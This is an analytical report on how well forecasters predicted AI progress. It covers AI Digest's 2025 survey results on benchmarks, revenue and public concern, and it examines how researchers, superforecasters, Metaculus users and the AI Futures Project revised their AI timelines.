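The respondents were probably more likely than most people to expect too much of AI in 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

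The last column of this table gives the change that the median respondent expected as a percentage of the change that occurred. A figure of 100% would mean the forecast was exactly right, and a lower one means the median respondent expected too little change.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
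| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible.

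Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so they show no general pessimism. The respondents also gave mixed forecasts of the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models.

The two best results are less impressive than they look. OpenAI announced o3's jump on FrontierMath while the survey was open. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The combined median of 40% fell between the two. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 people on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. A different mix of early and late forecasts would have made the combined median less accurate.

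The final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks either of two other leading models might have scored higher if tested. If so, the forecast was too low. Some respondents also predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. Based on their written reasons, Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the maximum.

### Why respondents missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

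A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Many said only that the test seemed hard, which doesn't imply any particular score, and did not extrapolate from earlier results. Others expected AI companies to keep good results quiet. A high score on a cybersecurity test suggests that a model could help attackers, so publishing it might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Anthropic did publish the winning score, so those respondents may have judged the technology well but misjudged what the company would disclose.

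The outdated record in the survey materials accounts for about half of the error. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding that to the true record of 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which is 10 points below the result instead of 20.

Respondents had good reasons to expect rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified. They thought that software problems suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they knew that companies were working specifically to raise their scores on this test. Many expected the steep climb to continue almost to saturation and forecast a score close to 90%.

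Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and can't fully explain why the result was only 80.9%. Faulty test problems may account for some of the gap. Otherwise, the respondents' mistake was to assume that scores would rise the rest of the way to the ceiling within the year. Some low forecasts came from people who started from 55% and apparently hadn't seen o3's reported 71.7%, which AI Digest added to the survey several weeks after it opened. Without those forecasts, the median would probably have been even further above the result.

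Respondents who shared a general view of AI could still disagree about a particular benchmark. On OSWorld, the optimists saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that time and effort would solve. The pessimists thought the tasks depended on understanding images, a weak point of language models. Epoch AI notes that a system can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, which few people seem to have known. A forecaster could have learned this by examining the tasks, but not from a chart of past scores.

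### Correcting the revenue forecast

Respondents expected revenue of $16 billion, and actual revenue was 1.9 times as much. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that it combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic by the end of the year and $0.1 billion for xAI in November. Epoch AI later put OpenAI's figure for the end of 2024 at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's at $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion without xAI.

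The median forecast implies that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, and the miss shrinks from $14.4 billion to $8.6 billion. The original error splits into two factors:

Result ÷ forecast = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.40) = 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

The first factor is the outdated starting figure. The second compares actual growth, 4.75 times, with the growth that respondents expected. The two contributed about equally. The corrected figure is uncertain because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* gives OpenAI only $5 billion at the start of 2025, which would make the corrected forecast about $20 billion.

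Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Starting from $6.4 billion, that gives $12.8 billion to $19.2 billion, so even the top of their range was far too low. Assuming the previous year's growth rate would continue would not have done much better. You and Bye estimate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024. The same growth in 2025 would have brought it to $19.8 billion, which is slightly further from the result than the forecasters' corrected figure. Growth sped up, though most people would have expected it to slow down, as it usually does when companies get larger.

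A forecaster could have got closer with the numbers in the survey by extrapolating each company separately. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or 2.25 times in eight months. Continuing that trend for the 16 months to the end of 2025 gives 3.6 × 2.25² = $18.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue was on course to grow tenfold in 15 months, or about 6.3-fold in 12, which would take it to $6.3 billion. The total is $24.5 billion. This method allows for the age of the OpenAI figure and for the growing share of the total that comes from a small company growing quickly. It is easy to recommend in hindsight, though, because OpenAI's revenue had risen by only $0.2 billion between June and August 2024, which someone at the time could have read as the start of a slowdown.

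Respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. If a company's revenue triples smoothly over a year, the annualized figure at the end is about 1.65 times the year's total. But Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because the survey's own figures were annualized and anyone who multiplied them would have produced an annualized forecast. At least one high-ranking respondent misread the question but still multiplied the survey's figures. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were ambiguous.

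The survey text also mentioned OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025. By the same calculation, a company that tripled its revenue and earned that total would end the year at an annualized rate of about $19 billion, more than the median forecast for all three companies combined. People have good reason to discount a company's predictions about itself, but the forecasters seem to have discounted this one too much or not noticed what it implied.

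Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% confident would contain the result. For revenue, only 58% of these ranges contained it, the lowest share on any question. Everyone was forecasting the same outcome, so one surprising year can produce a share this low even if people usually choose sensible ranges. Across the seven questions, an average of about three-quarters of ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%.

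A few weeks later, nine forecasters from a Harvard student group did a little better on revenue. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), they gave a median of $18.2 billion and a one-in-four chance of more than $26.2 billion. Their median was also too low, but the result was well within the range they considered possible.

### Why public concern barely moved

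The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, less than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classified as the advancement of computers or technology. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected 2% by the end of 2025. That forecast was too high by about 1.4 percentage points, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2.

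A few people forecast more than 5%, and some of them expected job losses and fears about AI safety to catch the public's attention. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents chose a small round number. If so, the median is weak evidence of how they thought AI would affect politics.

The share was still very low a year and a half after the survey closed. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the monthly figure for technology from March to September 2026 was never more than 1% after rounding. In September, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. People can name more than one problem, but most seem to name only one, since the answers add up to 133%.

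Concern about AI can therefore grow a lot without affecting this measure. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. A worker with this fear may still tell Gallup that the biggest problem is inflation. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' main priorities before the 2026 midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Anyone forecasting the answer to Gallup's monthly question has to predict wars and prices as well as AI.

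Some forecasters judged benchmarks and effects in the world separately. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff did particularly well, compared with other respondents, on Cybench, which rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than it. This is the group's own account and covers only the few staff members who shared their names, but it shows that forecasters don't have to be optimistic or pessimistic about every effect of AI.

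### Whether effects are harder to forecast

Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on effects in the world partly because they had fewer good data points to extrapolate from. Researchers test each new model on the same benchmarks, so scores accumulate quickly. Private companies may reveal their revenue only occasionally, often through press reports. The survey's figure for OpenAI's revenue was several months old.

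However, a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Respondents had a long monthly series for public concern, which was nearly flat, and their forecasts were wrong because they expected AI to change that trend. For FrontierMath, they had only a handful of scores near zero, followed by one sudden jump.

Errors probably also grow with the number of steps between the technology and the result. A benchmark score depends mainly on the model, the software around it and the test. Revenue also depends on how many people adopt a product, how much they use it and what the company charges. Errors in these quantities multiply. Suppose a company attracts 40% more customers than a forecaster expected and each spends 40% more. Its revenue will be 1.96 times the forecast, although neither error was very large. Revenue has no upper limit, but a benchmark score stops at 100%, so someone who forecast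 62% on Cybench could have underestimated the result by at most 38 points.

OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full amount. You and Bye point out that this inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. The survey added the two figures together, so its total depends partly on which company made the sale.

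Still, the errors on benchmarks and revenue differed less than the original numbers suggest. With both starting figures corrected, respondents anticipated 73% of the rise in scores on Cybench, the benchmark where their error was largest, and 64% of the rise in revenue. That gap is too small to show that one kind of question is harder to forecast.

### Why the economic error changed direction

Prieto's economic forecasts were slightly too high, and two years later the forecast for AI revenue was about half the actual figure. This may not be a real shift from overestimating to underestimating, because the earlier bias was small enough to be chance and the later error comes from a single question about one year.

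The questions also measured different things. The tournament's economic indicators, such as the weight of information technology in an index of large American companies, came from the stock market. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so progress in AI should raise them only if it surprises investors. They also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Revenue is what customers pay, and it can grow quickly even if everyone expected it to. So someone could have been right about AI in both years and still have made both errors.

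Timing probably also matters. You and Bye describe how ChatGPT and then GPT-4 took OpenAI's revenue from tens of millions of dollars a year to an annualized $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. They suggest that AI programming tools passed a similar threshold of usefulness in late 2025, since the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $105 billion by August 2026. If revenue jumps when models become good enough for a new kind of work, a forecaster who extends last year's growth will guess too low in some years and too high in others. Most of the tournament's questions were about dates too early for any of these jumps to show up.

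A difference between the two groups of forecasters is a less convincing explanation, because AI Digest's respondents were unusually confident that AI would soon transform the world. That confidence should have led them to overestimate revenue, but they underestimated it.

Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. The revenue figures count against this view, unless customers are paying for tools that don't help them much. The effect on employment fits it better. In McKinsey's survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who reported that AI had reduced their workforce was about half the 32% who had expected such declines a year earlier.

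AI may affect sales before it affects employment and politics, where change meets more resistance. Companies can buy an AI tool within weeks, but they may need years to reorganise their work around it, and voters may not respond until that has happened. Three results are too few to confirm this, and the people McKinsey surveyed in the two years may have worked at different companies. But a forecaster who raised all her estimates of AI's effects after underestimating revenue would have made her forecasts of job losses and public concern worse.

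## How forecasters revised their expectations

A forecaster who revises her forecast after a surprise hasn't necessarily made it more accurate. If she is predicting next year's benchmark score, she can soon check. But many of the best-known revisions since 2020 were to predictions of when AI will match people at all their work, and nobody yet knows when that will happen. We can still ask what made forecasters change their minds, and whether they responded to evidence as they should have.

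### How far a surprise should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster thinks AI progress is either fast or slow, and gives "fast" a 20% chance. She gives a benchmark score above 60% a 70% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of such a score is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. If the score is above 60%, her probability of fast progress should rise to 0.14 / 0.22, or 64%. Otherwise, it should fall to 0.06 / 0.78, or 8%.

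The size of the revision depends on how much more likely the result was under one hypothesis than under the other. If she had thought a high score 60% likely even with slow progress, the same result should have moved her only from 20% to 23%.

Before the result, she has a 22% chance of moving to 64% and a 78% chance of moving to 8%, which averages out at the 20% she started with. Any rational forecaster's possible revisions balance in this way, because if she expected to give a higher probability next year, on average, she should give it now. Small moves one way can still, as here, be more common than large moves the other way, so a run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove a mistake.

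A forecast that always stays 30 years ahead, as in Platt's Law, isn't irrational for that reason alone. Suppose a forecaster thinks every year has a 3% chance of bringing artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Her median date is about 23 years away. If a year passes without AGI, it is still about 23 years away, so the date has moved a year later. She could have predicted this shift, but it isn't an error, because only the arrival of AGI would have moved the date earlier.

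### A test of revisions that needs no outcome

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for people who revise a probability several times. It uses two quantities:

Movement = sum of (new probability − old probability)²

Uncertainty = p(1 − p)

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be growing more certain of the answer. The equality holds because, for a single revision from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). She knows p in advance and expects q to equal p on average, so the expected value of this difference is zero.

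Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance, then raises it to 15%, 30% and 60% before it happens. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.40² = 0.2825. Her uncertainty falls from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to zero. Her movement is about six times the fall in her uncertainty, which suggests that she overreacted or should have started higher.

But the equality holds only on average, so we can't prove anything from one path. If she had stayed at 5% until the answer came, a "yes" would have produced a movement of 0.9025 and a "no" only 0.0025. If the answer is "yes" one time in 20, the average is exactly 0.0475. Events given a 5% chance sometimes happen, and every path that ends in one will show a lot of movement. In the simplest version of the test, a path starting at 5% has to reach a movement of 0.95 before we can reject rationality at the usual 5% level.

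The test becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it when total movement is at least 3. A rational forecaster who always starts at 5% would need about 60 questions to reach that total. They applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 events by more than 3,000 people in the Good Judgment Project, and found 20% more movement than rational forecasters would be expected to show. People who revised their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others.

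Two biases could affect how forecasters revise their expectations. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs end up with views that reflect the latest news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after a routine model release and too little after a result like Minerva's.

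Most published AI timelines give only a date, and the test can't be applied to a date alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of revised expected values could come from a rational person with a wide enough range of possible outcomes. A forecaster who moves her date by ten years may have been very unsure all along. For the test to apply, she would have to publish how wide her range was each time, or answer a question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" at regular intervals.

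### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of timelines comes from AI Impacts, which has repeated Grace's 2016 survey three times. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those in the first two surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the fourth survey, which the researchers carried out in December 2024 but published in September 2026.

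Survey respondents estimated when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the median answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
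| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' expected wait until AI could do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The largest drop came between 2022 and 2023, probably because researchers saw ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released during that period.

The surveys mostly reached different researchers, however. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and from six conferences and journals afterwards. Only 10% of the people invited to the fourth survey responded. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If those people expect faster progress than academics do, their absence would make the shift in expectations look smaller than it was. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about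 AI.

The forecasts depend even more on how the question is worded than on the year it was asked. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents in the fourth survey put the date for every occupation 56 years after the date for every task. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for tasks moved two years earlier, while the median for occupations moved 26 years later. Since 2022, they have moved 17 and 66 years earlier, respectively. This is decent evidence that researchers as a group now expect faster progress, but we can't tell from it how much faster.

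The surveys' nearer milestones come closer to providing feedback. Alexander graded 32 of them in June 2023. For the 2016 survey, he found that the experts' median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six. The only result outside their 90% range was AI's failure to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. He called the forecasts "just right". For the 2022 survey, he found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none had come later.

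Part of that contrast was unavoidable. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so anything that had happened by June 2023 had to count as early. ChatGPT accounted for five of the nine, so those five were more like one surprise. But some of the errors are hard to excuse, because at least three of the milestones had happened before the survey. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027.

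Alexander suspects that respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten years for anything of medium difficulty. If so, the 2016 group may have been lucky that progress took about that long. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. The 2022 group, who had seen six more years of progress, said 2025. Across all 32 milestones, the median date moved three years later between the two surveys, half of the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept choosing the same wait.

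### The same people, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids the problem of changing respondents by surveying the same people repeatedly. The panel started in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. About once a month, they answer a new set of questions, called a wave, and explain their reasoning in writing. The institute plans to run the panel until 2028.

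In the first wave, the institute asked panellists how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level. It repeated the question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026.

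According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the eighth.

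New respondents can't explain these changes. But panellists disagreed a lot about which way to move, which the averages don't show. About 74% of the 264 stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. If everyone had been responding to the same clear evidence, we would expect fewer large falls. Some panellists may have read the news differently, and others may give a different answer each time someone asks. The institute could measure how much answers vary in this second way by repeating the question after a week or two, before much has happened in AI.

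The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between them. We would expect this if they had learned from the experts' better record on AI benchmarks or from the benchmarks themselves, but also if they had moved towards a view that had become more common. The question is about 2040, so nobody will know for a long time whether the revision was an improvement.

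### Metaculus and the jumping median

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so their timelines show how they reacted to particular events. One popular question is when someone will demonstrate a "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and convince judges that it is human.

Alexander writes that the community's date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, and then drifted later. In April 2022 it moved sharply earlier, and most commenters credited PaLM, a Google language model. PaLM used roughly the same technology as GPT-3 with more computing power, and it confirmed an existing theory about how much the extra computing power would help. ChatGPT and GPT-4 amazed the public but hardly moved the date.

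Alexander found this unimpressive. In his view, users cut 20 years after GPT-3, added 15 back for almost no reason, and then cut even more because of papers that confirmed what people already thought. One user defended the last cut by saying that even a predictable result removes uncertainty. That is correct under Bayes' rule if the user had been uncertain whether the theory would hold.

A forecaster's median date can change a lot when her beliefs have changed only a little. Suppose she thinks that either current methods are enough and AGI will come around 2030, or they aren't and it will come around 2055. If she gives the first possibility 45%, her median is around 2055. If a new paper leads her to raise that to 55%, her median drops to around 2030. A change of ten percentage points has moved her median by about 25 years. Some of the swings on Metaculus may have happened this way, though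 we would need the full distributions to know.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, offered another explanation for why people revise their timelines after famous releases. He wrote that the releases prompt people to revisit and discuss their timelines, and they then change their minds because of arguments they could have considered months earlier. He had not updated his own forecast on the question for almost two years when he returned to it in April and May 2022.

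Between 2025 and 2026, the Metaculus community moved its dates later. In late July 2026, its date for weakly general AI was August 2028. The passing of time explains part of such a shift, since anyone who had expected the event by then had to choose a later date. The question's rules may also matter. In 2022, a leading user was more worried about whether anyone would run all the required tests on one system than about whether a system could pass them. Forecasters who choose later dates for that reason haven't lowered their opinion of AI.

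### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their reasons along with their dates. In April 2025, their group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The scenario was a little faster than their median expectations at the time. That December, the group published a new model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, gives its central dates as May 2031 for AI that can do nearly all software development and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than in the old model. 一色 attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the old model had neglected.

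Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress had also been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, said that many others had moved their dates further into the future that year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were.

About three months after publishing the new model, the group changed direction. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Their forecasts rely on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months instead of every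 5.5. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage, from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of the faster trend and the lower requirement. In April 2026, the best AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three-year tasks takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Reaching one-year tasks takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. So the faster trend saves about 18 months and the lower requirement about six. The group's model is more complicated and has growth speeding up, so its dates are earlier. But if the proportions are similar, about three-quarters of the change in the forecast came from a measured trend and a quarter from Kokotajlo's impression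 of one release.

The next update, in August, added two ways of predicting the same milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

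Months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

This gave spring 2028, close to what he already believed. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who guessed the inputs knew what date they expected. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before choosing his uplift figures.

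The forecasters also clarified what they were forecasting. Some had already been assuming that only technical difficulty would slow AI down, and afterward they all adopted this assumption. Anyone who had previously allowed for government restrictions would therefore give an earlier date, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters called this very unexpected. They all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the best human researchers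 without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

If METR's estimate is right, a large revision was justified, but METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.2, which is much less surprising. Lifland's group wrote quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that they might have made errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

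A revision in December 2025 moved the forecast date later, and three revisions in 2026 moved it earlier. Four revisions are too few to show overreaction, and they concern different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable. But if AI does take over AI research in 2027, the December 2025 revision, though careful, will have made the forecast worse.

### Which input was wrong?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential timeline model of the early 2020s. Her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. It then estimated when developers could afford that much. Her median estimate was 2052, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

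Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, takes the late 2020s to the 2040s as the current range of opinion. It attributes the lateness of Cotra's first date to her underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers get the same result with less computation. Cotra expected these improvements to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the later estimate is 3 times. Together with growth in computing power itself, this raises the estimated growth in effective computation from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year.

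The gap that developers had to cross was roughly a factor of a trillion, or 12 powers of ten. At a constant rate of growth:

Years needed = 12 / log₁₀(annual growth factor)

Growth of 3.6 times a year gives a date 22 years after 2020, and growth of 10.7 times a year gives one 12 years after. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years. This calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, but it shows that changing one rate can move the date by almost a decade. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later version of Cotra's model, he got 2030.

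Cotra based her estimate of the rate of progress mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, then lowered it because she thought progress would be slower on harder problems. Later research suggested that progress was faster on harder problems, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on easy tasks. She had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

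*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra went seriously wrong on a different input, the computation that AGI requires, and treats this as the hard part. At the newer growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement changes the date by only about a year. But the comparisons in Cotra's report differ by many factors of ten, so the requirement could still matter a great deal. Researchers have measured growth since 2020, but nobody can measure the requirement until someone builds AGI. The retrospective finds the corrected date of 2030 plausible because it matches what people now expect, so it is checking an old forecast against newer ones.

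Cotra revised her own forecast in 2022 for reasons other than this error. Alexander describes four, about one and a half of which came from language models being more impressive than she expected. Another was that she lowered the bar for what counted as transformative AI, and the rest were corrections to other inputs. She wrote that the changes came largely from thinking and talking about the subject more, rather than from events.

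A commenter on Astral Codex Ten found this suspicious. He asked why she had moved in the same direction as everyone around her if events hadn't changed her mind. He suggested that social pressure may have fixed an acceptable answer in advance, and that with a better figure for algorithmic progress she might have adjusted something else to get a similar date. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available and had little freedom to choose another number. The commenter answered that she had found several other ways to shorten the timeline in her 2022 revision, so the model left room for choice. He also admitted that his theory is very hard to disprove. Moving in the same direction as others doesn't show that someone gave in to social pressure, because other people's arguments can be good evidence.

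### Reacting to a release and correcting a mistake

Reacting to the latest release can improve a forecast. In AI Digest's survey, FrontierMath forecasts made after o3's announcement were too high, but they were closer to the result than earlier forecasts. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that before 2025 began, o3's score had already passed the earlier group's median forecast for the end of that year, so later respondents had to take it into account.

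A forecaster who can say which of her assumptions failed is more likely to learn something that stays useful after a benchmark is saturated, when knowing the latest score no longer helps much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is an unusually clear example. Its author had expected AI to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests. He now thinks the multiple is about 20, and refers readers to the earlier post in which he made the error. If task length doubles every four months, the difference is about nine months of progress.

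He also took this as a reason to expect faster AI progress in general that year. That inference is less secure, because he estimates in the same post that, on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, AI can handle tasks only a half to a third as long as METR's tests suggest.

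## Whether accuracy improved from round to round

If forecasters learn from their results, later forecasts should be better than earlier ones. The table lists the main rounds since 2016 in the order people made their forecasts. "Too low" means forecasters expected less progress than AI made.

| Made | Forecasters | Question | Time ahead | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Dates of milestones | Up to 7 years | Median dates | 6 came sooner, 6 later | Balanced |
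| 2019–20 | Metaculus, first set | 34 AI questions | Varied | Various | Various | No clear bias |
| After early 2020 | Metaculus tournament | Benchmarks | 6 months or more | Various | Various | Too low |
| August 2021 | Hypermind contest | MATH; MMLU | 10 months | 12.7%; 57.1% | 50.3%; 67.5% | Too low |
| July 2022 | Hypermind contest | MATH; MMLU | 11 months | 64.1%; 72.5% | 69.6%; 86.4% | Too low |
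| July 2022 | Steinhardt | MATH; MMLU | 11 months | 73%; 82% | 69.6%; 86.4% | Slightly too high; too low |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Dates of milestones | Under a year | Median dates | 9 came sooner, none later | Too low |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | MATH | About 2 years | About 80% | 94.8% | Too low |
| November 2024–January 2025 | AI Digest survey | Five benchmarks | About a year | Median scores | 2 nearly exact, 2 higher, 1 lower | Mixed |
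| April 2025 | *AI 2027* team | SWE-bench Verified | A few months | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| November–December 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section | About a year | 14% | 33% or more | Too low |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | METR's 80% time horizon | About 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

### A lower score the second time

Metaculus forecasters did worse on the second set of AI questions, which came from a tournament, than on the first. In Prieto's comparison, the average log score on numerical questions fell from 1.766 to 0.701, on a scale where a flat forecast scores zero. The average across all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. If these scores use natural logarithms, forecasts typically gave the actual result nearly six times the density of a flat forecast in the first set, twice the density in the tournament, and almost nine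 times the density across Metaculus.

The gap of 1.07 between the two sets' averages is probably not due only to the small size of the first set, which has 11 questions. The middle half of the tournament's scores ran from −0.165 to 1.502. If scores in the first set varied as much, an average of 11 would typically be off by about 0.4.

Prieto suggests that the tournament's questions were harder, or that people put less effort into them despite the prize money. Questions with more forecasters didn't get better scores, so the size of the crowd doesn't seem to matter, though nearly all the questions had at least 25 forecasters. He also doesn't blame unlucky timing, because none of the biggest misses looked to him like a case where a paper came out the day before the deadline and changed the answer.

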